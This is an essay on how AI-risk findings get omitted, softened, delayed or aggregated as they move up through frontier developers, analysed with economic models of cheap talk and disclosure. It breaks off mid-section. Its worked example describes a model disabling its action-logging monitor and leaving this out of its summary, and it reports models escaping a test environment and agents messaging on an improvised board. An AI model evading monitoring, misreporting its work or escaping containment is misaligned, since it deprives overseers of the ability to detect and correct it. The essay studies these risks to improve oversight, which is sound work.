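# How safety-relevant information is distorted on its way up inside AI developers

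## How a risk finding reaches the people who decide

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Each of the three has published a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The people who run the tests seldom make that decision. The decision-maker is whoever can approve, delay or stop a training run, test or release, whether an executive, a committee or the board of directors.

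Upward reporting means passing what staff or monitoring tools find to people with more authority. Escalation means taking a particular concern to someone with the authority to act on it. Distortion is any difference between what the testers found and what the decision-maker comes to believe, whether through omission, softening, delay or summary. The definition applies regardless of motive, so a manager who buries a result distorts it, and a conscientious one who condenses forty pages into one may do so too.

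### One finding on its way up

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a frontier developer gives a forthcoming model 200 attempts at a long programming task inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the company's other systems. In six attempts, the model tries to switch off the program that logs its actions. In two of those, it succeeds, finishes the task and leaves the episode out of its closing summary. The evaluator has the logs, which are verifiable evidence because anyone with access can check them. She also thinks that longer tasks would bring out the behaviour more often and that the model may have recognised it was being tested, but a reader would have to take these two opinions on trust.

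She first has to judge whether she has a finding at all, because logging software also fails for ordinary reasons. When an automated monitor catches the behaviour, that judgement has a time limit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the alert process that the company set up after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators with more computing power, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. When a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm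 is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This gives engineers near the bottom of the company a small part of the decision, and because the default favours stopping, an engineer with doubts does not have to persuade anyone first. It works only for monitored activity. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

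Suppose the evaluator decides that the behaviour is real and tells her team lead. The lead has thirty other results that week and must judge how serious this one is and who else should hear of it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, refers to an incident response plan under which staff assess whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, grade its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Whoever grades the severity therefore also largely determines who hears about the event. In the invented case, the lead writes one line in a weekly summary, saying that the model interfered with logging in 3% of runs. The line is accurate but leaves out the two successes, the model's failure to mention them and the evaluator's guess about longer tasks.

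The research manager, who is responsible for the model's progress, asks for a fix. An engineer adds an instruction to leave the logging program alone and runs the task fifty more times without seeing any interference. The manager reports the issue as mitigated, with no recurrence in retesting, but doesn't mention that this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the instruction had changed nothing and the true rate of interference were still 3%, fifty independent runs would show no interference about 22% of the time (0.97 to the fiftieth power).

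The finding now enters a formal document, where its category affects what happens next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, staff compile test results and noteworthy observations into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and crossing either one triggers set requirements. OpenAI lists a model's tendency to undermine its own safeguards separately, as a research category, and it affects the outcome only if the model has already reached High or Critical in a tracked area. The argument for the safeguards must then hold up despite that tendency. The hypothetical finding would cross no threshold by itself and would be reported as a remark accompanying other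 results.

A safety committee then uses the report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or concludes that it needs to investigate further. The chief executive receives the recommendation and the reasons for it. In the invented case, he reads that the model crossed no threshold and that staff have mitigated a logging issue, while the board learns that the model passed its review.

This kind of compression can also carry alarm upward quickly. In August 2026, a few days of test results on Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI had condensed many separate test scores into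 one phrase and acted on it. This is a single case, and the account is the company's own, but cyber capability, unlike the subject of the invented finding, already had a threshold and a planned response.

### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, the reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal advisory committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, makes every final decision and accepts whatever risk remains after safeguards. He can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The group aims to recommend measures that reduce the risk while being as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so it weighs disruption against safety to some extent before the chief executive sees anything.

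The Safety and Security Committee sits above him. It is a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and the Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment research at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases it finds unsafe. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had also held up other models.

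The committee has real power and has used it, but its information is weaker. The members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. The committee may demand any report from management, but it has to know there is something to ask for. In the invented case, nothing in the board's papers would prompt the committee to ask about logging.

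Accounts conflict on how the middle of OpenAI's reporting chain changed during 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told the outlet that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that different senior people are now responsible for different risks. TNW noted that this leaves no single team with the whole picture, but that warnings may be more likely to be acted on when they come from analysts who sit beside the engineers, since a central team can become a place where warnings are merely filed. The arrangement seems least suited to a finding like the invented one, which belongs to none of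 the named areas.

The number of occasions for a decision is also growing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This would add a formal checkpoint in the middle of training, well before the release decision. OpenAI was still developing the framework.

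Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. Before a deployment goes ahead, they share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can elect a majority of the directors, but the policy gives it no vote on individual models, so its influence on a release is indirect.

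The Responsible Scaling Officer's double role goes against advice from older industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a chief risk officer who challenges executives' decisions but makes none of them, because doing both creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's arrangement does have the advantage of removing a layer between risk findings and decisions, since the official in charge of safety is a decision-maker and does not have to persuade one.

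Google DeepMind divides this job among several councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an early-warning threshold triggers a response plan, which goes for approval to bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. These bodies approve as well as advise, but the framework doesn't specify which of them makes the final decision in a given case. A warning meant for directors also has more levels to pass through, because DeepMind's chief executive reports to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, who reports to Alphabet's board. Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since the versions described here.

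### Forms of distortion

A finding can change on the way up in at least five ways, and the invented case contains most of them. Omission leaves out part of the finding, as when the team lead left out the two successful attempts. Softening keeps the fact but weakens the words or the number, as when "tried to disable logging" becomes "interacted unexpectedly with logging tools".

Delay means that the whole finding arrives, but too late to change a decision. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, an internal team at OpenAI noticed around 26 May 2026 that AI agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of its significance.

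Aggregation hides a finding in an average. If the evaluator's test is one of forty, each with 200 runs, and the other thirty-nine find no problems, someone summarizing the results can truthfully report that the model behaved acceptably in 99.9% of 8,000 runs. Reclassification moves the finding into a category with milder consequences. If the team lead had filed the six attempts as a fault in the test software, an engineer would have repaired the software and no committee would have heard about the attempts. Classification can also err towards caution. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

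An outsider can later find a delay by checking the dates, and an omission by comparing the summary with the logs. Softening is harder to prove, because two honest people may describe the same six attempts in different words.

### The arithmetic of layers

Small losses multiply. Suppose that a warning must pass through four layers, say the team lead, the research manager, the safety committee and the chief executive, before it reaches the board, and that each passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it arrives is

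0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

If a warning has to go through four layers, and each layer passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, only about 41% reach the top. With three layers, about 51% do. For 90% to get through four layers, each layer would have to pass on about 97%. Risk estimates can shrink in the same way even when every layer reports them. If each of four layers lowers the stated risk by a fifth, an evaluator's estimate of 10% reaches the board as roughly 4%.

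The 0.8 is made up for illustration, and the multiplication assumes independence, meaning that one layer's decision to pass on a warning doesn't affect whether the next layer does. In a real company it probably does. If all four layers block the same warnings, such as those that threaten a release date, 80% of warnings arrive, but if each layer blocks a different fifth of them, only 20% do. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, so 0.41 shows how losses can build up and is not an estimate for any actual developer. Independence matters just as much for the remedies. Adding a second route that bypasses all four layers, such as an internal audit team that reports to the board, and that also works four times in five, would raise the chance of arrival from 0.41 to 0.88, but only if its failures are independent of the first route's.

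Campos and colleagues give a reason to expect the layers to fail together. They warn that incentives to perform and to report good news can filter out bad news at each level of management, until senior management receives only a small fraction of the information relevant to its decisions about risk. Leaders then systematically underestimate the danger, which is worse than making random errors because errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Campos and colleagues present this as a general lesson about organisational culture and offer no measurements from AI developers.

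There are four explanations for what happens to warnings on the way up. The first, based on incentives, is that the people who report want different decisions from those their superiors would make if fully informed, and slant their reports to get them. The second is that organisations lose warnings nobody is trying to hide, because the knowledge is spread across separate teams and no one recognises what the pieces mean together. The third is that leaders are at fault, because they already know of the danger or have arranged matters so that they don't have to find out. The fourth, offered by the developers themselves, is that their existing channels mostly work and serious findings do reach the people who can act on them.

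## Why reports bend when aims differ: the cheap-talk model

Suppose that the research manager and the chief executive in the invented case both want more caution when a model is more dangerous. They disagree only about how much caution a given danger justifies, and each knows the other's view. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled this kind of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, this disagreement keeps much of what the manager knows from reaching the executive, even though she does not deceive him and he makes no mistakes.

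The model concerns cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot check. A reporter observes the risk that an AI model poses, a number θ between 0 and 1. The decision-maker knows only that every value is equally likely. He hears her report and chooses a level of caution y on the same scale, which might stand for the length of a delay or the strength of the safeguards. He wants caution to match risk, and his loss is

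(y − θ)²,

so an error twice as large costs him four times as much. The reporter wants less caution than he does by a fixed amount b, her bias. Her loss is

(y − (θ − b))².

If b is 0.1 and the risk is 0.6, the receiver would choose 0.6 if he knew the risk, but the sender would like him to choose 0.5. Both know b. Crawford and Sobel gave their sender a bias towards higher actions. Here she is biased towards lower ones, which doesn't change the mathematics.

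### Why exact reports fail

Suppose the decision-maker takes reported numbers at face value. A reporter who sees a risk of 0.6 does best to report 0.5, because that gets her exactly the caution she wants. He knows her bias, so he learns to add 0.1 to whatever she reports. Once she expects this, she reports 0.4, and he has to add 0.2. However much he corrects, she gains by understating the risk a little more, so they never settle on a rule that lets him recover her exact estimate. A lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention and, without admitting it, describes the conflict as more serious than it is.

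Less exact reporting can be stable. A way of reporting and a way of responding form an equilibrium when neither person would gain by changing theirs alone. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of this game, the reporter divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval the risk lies in.

### A bias of one tenth

With b = 0.1, the reporter can credibly send at most two distinct messages. Call them "low" and "high". The boundary between them settles at a risk of 0.7. Suppose it starts at 0.5, so the decision-maker responds with the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.25 and 0.75. A reporter who sees a risk of 0.55 wants caution of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so she says "low". So does anyone who sees a risk below 0.6. The decision-maker anticipates this and raises his responses to 0.3 and 0.8, which leads reporters who see risks up to 0.65 to say "low" as well. The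 boundary keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps towards 0.7.

The cutoff stops moving at 0.7. "Low" now covers every risk below 0.7 and leads to caution of 0.35, while "high" covers the rest and leads to 0.85. A reporter who sees exactly 0.7 wants caution of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from either response, so she is indifferent. At 0.65 she prefers "low" and at 0.75 she prefers "high". The two words are credible because they are too coarse for her to understate the risk slightly. If she said "low" at 0.75, she would get much less caution than even she wants.

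Within an interval of width w, the decision-maker's average squared error is w²/12. His expected loss is therefore

0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12 ≈ 0.029 + 0.002 = 0.031.

With no report, he would choose 0.5 every time and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the same 0.031 for a bias of the same size in the opposite direction.

In the cheap-talk model, more than nine-tenths of the remaining loss comes from reassuring reports of "low" risk, which leave out most of the information. The decision-maker applies a caution level of 0.35 after any such report. If the true risk is 0.69, that is about half the caution he would want if he knew. If it is 0.01, he burdens a nearly harmless AI model.

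The same reasoning gives the general condition. For the reporter to be indifferent at every boundary, each interval must be 4b longer than the next one up the scale. If the top interval has length d, then N intervals have a total length of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b. That total has to equal 1 and d has to be positive, so N messages can survive only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Two messages require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24.

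| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Expected loss | Loss as a share of the loss with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 100% |

When the bias b is 0.25 or more, the reporter conveys nothing. A company cannot avoid the limit by redesigning its forms. If b is 0.1 and the severity scale has ten grades, staff may use all ten, but the decision-maker can draw only two different conclusions from them.

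Communication can fail even when the bias is small. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the reports and the reporter, knowing this, puts no information into them. Both would do better with informative reports, but neither can bring that about alone. Leaders who have stopped reading risk summaries and staff who have stopped taking care over them could be stuck in this equilibrium even if they want nearly the same things.

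### What an undeceived listener loses

In the example, the decision-maker chooses 0.35 seven times in ten and 0.85 three times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average risk. He doesn't underestimate danger overall, but he loses the ability to tell one danger from another. Campos and colleagues instead described filtered reports leading executives to underestimate risk systematically, which happens only if executives also fail to allow for the bias of the people reporting to them. A chief executive who learns to discount his managers' optimism can correct the underestimation but can't recover the lost detail.

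The reporter loses as well. Wolitzky shows that the reporter's expected loss equals the decision-maker's plus b². In the example, her loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if she could commit in advance to reporting exactly. So a manager has good reason to accept checks on her reporting before she knows the results, even though she may resent them once a bad result is in.

An evaluator may instead want more caution than the chief executive does, again by 0.1. The boundary then moves to 0.3, and "high" covers every risk above that. It leads to caution of only 0.65, compared with 0.85 when the word comes from a manager who wants to release the model. Executives who discount warnings from habitually cautious safety staff may therefore be responding sensibly to those people's known preferences, without doubting their honesty. But they then respond to a risk of 0.95 in the same way as a risk of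 0.35.

A report can be credible about how two things compare even when it is not credible about the absolute level of either. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants only to sell one of them. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that either is good, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a team lead who wants a release almost regardless of the risks might still be credible about which of two dangers is worse. Wolitzky cautions that such results may not be robust. A team lead who would find one of the dangers more awkward to fix also has a reason to slant the comparison.

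### When the listener can check

Everything so far assumes the decision-maker cannot check what he hears. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied reporters who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and reached nearly the opposite result.

Suppose a reporter wants as little caution as possible, whatever the risk. Under cheap talk she would convey nothing. Now suppose she holds a test result that proves the true risk, and the decision-maker knows she holds it. If he responded to silence with caution of 0.5, every reporter with a risk below 0.5 would show her result. Silence would then imply a risk between 0.5 and 1, so he would respond with 0.75. Reporters with risks below 0.75 would now show their results, which would raise his response to silence to 0.875, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with every reporter disclosing, because the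 decision-maker treats silence as the worst possible news.

Unravelling fails if the decision-maker cannot tell whether the reporter has a result, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A reporter who withholds a bad result then looks the same as one who has nothing to report. Suppose there is a 75% chance that someone ran the test. In equilibrium the reporter withholds every result above two-thirds, and the decision-maker responds to silence with caution of two-thirds. Half of the silent reporters are withholding a result. Even when the chance that a result exists is 99%, she can still withhold anything above about 0.91. The results she withholds are the worst ones, which he most needs. A complete register of the tests that staff have run, kept by someone other than the reporter, would prevent this by showing him whether she has a result.

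How much a reporter discloses also depends on what she can prove. Applied to a reporter who wants less caution, a result in Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) implies full disclosure if she can prove that the risk is no higher than she states. If she can prove only that the risk is at least some level, she will seldom want to. Such evidence still rules out babbling, because at the highest risks even she wants a great deal of caution and would rather show the proof than let the decision-maker choose a caution level of 0.5. But with b = 0.1, the best remaining outcome is still the one with two messages.

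### Which kind of statement is an AI evaluation result?

An evaluation result contains both kinds of statement. In the invented case, the logs are verifiable, while the evaluator's guess about longer tasks and the manager's belief in the fix are cheap talk.

Verifiable evidence is also better at establishing risk than safety. A log of a model switching off its monitor proves that the model can do this and sometimes does, so the risk is at least that large. A clean result, like the manager's fifty retests, is much weaker evidence that the risk is below some limit. Even many more clean runs would be little evidence of how the model behaves on longer tasks or with different tools, or of whether it behaved well because it recognised the test. A reporter who wants a release therefore has little reason to show the proof that evaluations are best at producing, and the proof of safety that would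 set off unravelling is the hardest for them to produce.

Developers can shift this balance by deciding in advance how to treat missing proof. OpenAI assumes that a model has crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule it out, which penalizes silence, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument. The rule works best when reassuring evidence can be obtained. When it can't, safe and dangerous models look alike and the company has to restrict both, which gives managers a reason to press for a looser reading of "cannot rule out".

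Even a log is verifiable only to someone who will open it and can understand it. A chief executive who reads a two-page summary is in practice listening to cheap talk, unless the reporter expects somebody to compare the summary with the logs later. Because reporters may expect such a check, most internal reports fall somewhere between the two theories. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground by attaching a penalty to false statements, whether from conscience or the risk of exposure. Blume and colleagues note that as this penalty shrinks towards zero, Kartik's predictions approach the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, which would be the two-message outcome in the example. So even a faint dislike of lying may help a company avoid babbling.

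### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested the theory by pairing subjects and showing one of them, the sender, a randomly drawn state. The sender sends a message to the other subject, the receiver, who then chooses an action. Both earn money according to the state and the action. The payments reward the receiver for matching the action to the state and give the sender a reason to misstate it. Experimenters can change the payments to make the conflict of interest larger or smaller.

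Cai and Wang (2006) ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less when their preferences were further from the receivers', and average earnings were very close to the prediction for the most informative equilibrium. But senders told more of the truth, and receivers relied more on their messages, than the theory allows, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

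Overcommunication has turned up repeatedly since. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had the same Taiwanese subjects play a game with five possible states and a simpler version with three. They found overcommunication again, although behaviour in the simpler game was closer to the theory. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments, which support the prediction that senders convey less information as preferences diverge, but give little or no support to the prediction that senders divide the scale into intervals. Senders tend to add a roughly constant amount to the truth, so an alert receiver can work out more than he could in equilibrium.

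Researchers disagree about why. Lafky, Lai and Lim contrast explanations based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying, with those based on limited strategic thinking. In the second, people start from the truth and take only a step or two of the reasoning that undermines exact reports. She subtracts 0.1, he adds it back, and neither goes much further. The difference matters for a company because a dislike of lying might last for years, but managers who report to the same executives every week have plenty of time to work out a few more steps. Hsieh and Wang's simpler game gives some support to the concern that exact reporting would then erode, since subjects came closer to the theory when the strategy was easier to see.

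Frechette (2017) compared verifiable messages, which the receiver could trust to be true, with messages that senders could falsify, and varied how firmly senders had to commit to a reporting rule in advance. Verifiable messages made senders more informative and receivers more willing to act on what they heard. Subjects conveyed more information than the theory predicts when messages were verifiable and less when they were not. The shortfall does not necessarily contradict the overcommunication Cai and Wang found, because Frechette's senders could sometimes bind themselves to a rule, and in those cases the theory predicts more information than it does for plain cheap talk.

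The decline in information as bias grows does not seem to depend on human psychology. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in language models, describes simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which software agents learned to play Crawford and Sobel's game by trial and error. The agents also tended to convey less information as bias increased.

The exact number of messages the model predicts is less robust. Blume and colleagues show that with a bias of 0.1, randomly garbling one message in 126 can allow three distinct messages instead of two and reduce the expected loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. In the mirrored version, the decision-maker responds a little less strongly to an extreme warning because it might be an error, which makes the reporter more willing to send it. The gain is too small to justify garbling real risk reports. But because so little noise changes the predicted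 number of messages, that number is a poor guide to how many grades of warning will remain distinct in a real organisation.

The model is more reliable for comparisons. If a developer ties a manager's bonus more closely to a launch date, the theory and the experiments both suggest that her risk reports will become less informative, even if the executives reading them know about the bonus. The experiments also suggest a way for executives to correct the reports. If teams understate risk by a fairly constant amount, executives can estimate that amount by comparing past reports with what later happened, then add it back, at least until the teams notice and start to allow for it.

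## Careers, layers of management and handing over the decision

The cheap-talk model assumes that the reporter already wants less caution and speaks directly to the decision-maker. In a company, pay and promotion produce much of that bias, several managers may stand between the evaluator and the chief executive, and the chief executive can delegate the decision instead of asking for a report. Economists have modelled each of these complications.

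### What a career does to bad news

A manager can often judge an analyst's work only by comparing it with his own impression. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models an analyst who investigates a question and also picks up hints of what her manager thinks. The manager has his own imperfect view and pays her more when her answer is close to it. This gives her a reason to work, because both are estimating the same truth and careful work usually brings her closer to his view. It also gives her a reason to shift her answer towards what she has heard he believes.

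Suppose the evaluator's tests suggest a risk of 0.6, but she has heard that the research manager expects about 0.2, so she reports 0.45. Her report now partly reflects his own opinion, and he can't correct for that because he doesn't know what she had heard. This can happen even if neither of them wants a release. If he had expected 0.9, the same evaluator would have overstated the risk. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in exchange for honesty, and that decisions are likely to become more centralised. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions can itself create yes-men.

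*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models a manager whose effort makes a project more likely to succeed but is hidden from her employer. Partway through, she privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it to her employer, who then continues or cancels the project. The best contract pays her most if the project succeeds, least if it fails without warning, and an amount in between if she warns her employer and the employer cancels it.

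Suppose a manager gets a bonus of 100 for success, nothing for failure and 40 for giving a warning. If she sees a 30% chance of success, she expects 30 from keeping quiet, so she warns. If she sees a 50% chance, she expects 50 and keeps quiet. If a warning paid nothing, she would keep quiet in both cases.

Paying the manager for warnings weakens her incentive to work. A finished project gives some evidence of how hard she tried, but nobody learns how a cancelled one would have turned out, so a lazy manager can collect the 40 for a warning as easily as an unlucky one. The employer then has to raise the bonus for success to keep her working. Levitt and Snyder found that the employer therefore gains by promising to continue some projects that it expects to lose money. If success earns 30 and failure costs 30, a project breaks even at a 50% chance of success. With the bonus at 100, an employer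 who cancels every project below that point has to pay 50 for a warning, compared with 40 if it cancels only those below 40%. If the employer can't make such a promise, warnings may reduce effort so much that it stops asking for them. It can make the promise credible by keeping the three payments and letting the manager cancel the project herself.

A developer should hesitate to copy the promise, because the employer in this model bears the whole loss from a project it should have cancelled, while people outside the company could bear most of the loss from a dangerous AI model. Other parts of the theory transfer more easily. The employer pays nothing extra for warnings if it can respond to them and still see how the project turns out, as when it buys a fallback technology that pays off only if the project fails. People who were not involved in the project can also report on it freely, which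 is how Levitt and Snyder explain the value of independent auditors. However, an auditor who has missed something has a reason to hide that mistake.

### Passing a finding through managers

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a supervisor who sits between an employer and a worker and sometimes obtains proof of something the worker would rather hide. The supervisor can withhold the proof but can't forge it. In the model, the worker can offer him money to keep quiet, though in most offices the offer is favours. To get the proof, the employer has to reward the supervisor by at least as much as the worker would give to suppress it. If a delayed launch would cost a team $50,000 in bonuses, and the team could offer favours worth that much to the supervisor, a $10,000 reward for reporting problems would not be enough.

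A chain of managers can do little harm if they don't collude. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the chief executive sets caution at 0.35 after hearing "low" and at 0.85 after hearing "high". Suppose the report passes through a manager who wants caution to be lower than the chief executive does by some amount c. When he hears "high", he expects a risk of 0.85 and would like caution of 0.85 − c. He relays the word faithfully if that is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, which is true when c is below 0.25. Ten such managers in a row would pass the report on unchanged. But a single manager with a bias of 0.3 would say "low" every time, and the chief executive would learn nothing.

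*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) proves that when nobody randomises, the order of the intermediaries makes no difference and none of them can improve on a direct conversation. In this model, removing a layer helps only if it removes a manager whose bias was blocking the message, whereas if each of four layers lost a fifth of all warnings, removing any of them would help.

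An intermediary who behaves less predictably can add information. Formulas in a 2011 appendix by Ambrus and colleagues cover a reporter with a bias of 0.3 toward less caution, which is too large for her to convey anything to the chief executive directly. If she reports instead to a safety lead who wants 0.1 more caution than the chief executive does, there is an equilibrium in which she says "high" for risks above 0.8. The safety lead relays every "high" and also upgrades three in eight of her "low" reports at random. Because "high" now includes some lesser risks, the chief executive responds to it with caution of only 0.6, which is low enough that she is willing to say it. His expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.073. The safety lead doesn't have to randomise deliberately if the others are slightly unsure how cautious he is.

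A report can also reach the chief executive intact if the evaluator tells two intermediaries at once and each reports separately. The appendix considers two intermediaries with biases of 0.8, either of whom would block the two-word report if it had to pass through him. If the chief executive assumes the worst when their accounts conflict, neither intermediary gains by changing the message alone. However, both would gain by agreeing to change it together, and an honest mistake by either would trigger the maximum response.

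Mahzoon (2022), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, modelled a chain in which each agent can conceal some or all of the information she receives. He proved that it is enough to study equilibria in which only the first agent conceals anything, because she can foresee what the people above her would remove and leaves it out herself. An investigator who compared what each manager received and passed on might therefore find no discrepancy, because the evaluator had already left the material out of her first draft. In the same model, when the final decision has only two options, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information reaches the top, however long the chain is.

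A developer could let the evaluator go over her manager's head, but *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) explains why a firm might sensibly forbid it. In the paper's model, a middle manager recruits a subordinate who could one day do his job. If she turns out to be capable and he is not, she would like to tell top management, which might promote her in his place. The easier it is for her to do so, the less he wants to hire anyone capable. If her messages have to go through him, he no longer faces that threat and looks for the best recruit he can find, since good results help him keep his job.

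In the working-paper version (2000), fully open communication is best only if top management has some control over the manager's hiring, future output matters more than present output, or open channels have benefits besides exposing weak managers. Learning about dangerous AI models is a benefit of that last kind, so the theory allows for a channel that carries only safety findings. However, safety findings are hard to separate from reports on managers. An evaluator who tells the board that her manager left two successful attempts out of his summary is reporting on the manager as well as the model. Friebel and Raith predict more open communication in firms where several people share hiring decisions, which suggests that a developer opening a safety channel should also stop managers from choosing their own evaluators.

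### Giving the decision away

If a report will lose most of the information, the decision-maker can let the better-informed person decide. In the example, a research manager with a bias of b = 0.1 would set caution 0.1 below the level the chief executive would want. The chief executive then loses b², or 0.01, about a third of the 0.031 he loses by asking for a report. He loses less because her error is small and constant, and her decision uses everything she knows.

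Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares delegating a decision with keeping it and relying on a subordinate's report. It favours delegation unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the uniform example, delegating to someone with bias b produces a loss of b², while deciding with no report produces a loss of 1/12. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29. Cheap talk already conveys nothing at 0.25, so beyond 0.29 the chief executive does better to decide without a report.

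He should stop delegating sooner when he is less uncertain. If earlier tests have confined the risk to a range 0.3 wide, choosing the middle of the range gives him an expected loss of 0.3²/12, or 0.0075. That is less than the 0.01 he would lose by delegating to the same manager, so he should now decide himself. On this reasoning, executives have more to gain from delegating decisions about unfamiliar models than about minor updates, contrary to the instinct to keep the hardest decisions at the top.

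Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than handing over the decision outright, unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose a manager proposes a level of caution and the chief executive either accepts it or imposes full caution of 1. If the manager proposed the level she wanted for a risk above 0.9, he would work out the risk and veto the proposal, so near the top of the scale she makes the same proposal for a range of risks. In one equilibrium she proposes 0.7 for every risk between 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.9 for every risk above that. Each proposal is just cautious enough for him to accept. Compared with handing over the decision, he gains on the risks above 0.9 but loses twice as much on those between 0.8 and 0.9, so his total loss rises from 0.0100 to 0.0107.

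The chief executive can do better by keeping the decision and committing beforehand to a short list of responses. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies a principal who can commit only to restricting her choices in this way. The best list is shifted towards the reporter's preferences, so the reporter loses less by reporting accurately. With a bias of 0.1, the chief executive would keep only 0.26 and 0.74, instead of the 0.35 and 0.85 he would choose freely. The boundary between "low" and "high" then moves from 0.7 to 0.6, and his loss falls from 0.031 to 0.026. Such a list gives him a lower expected loss than delegation once the bias reaches about 0.2 (see the table of expected losses).

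| Bias b | Ask for a report | Delegate | Ask, with the best two fixed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.058 |

A safety framework that sets a few packages of safeguards in advance could work like this. But each package has to be a little laxer than the executive would want after hearing an honest report, and he has to resist tightening it.

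### Product team or safety team

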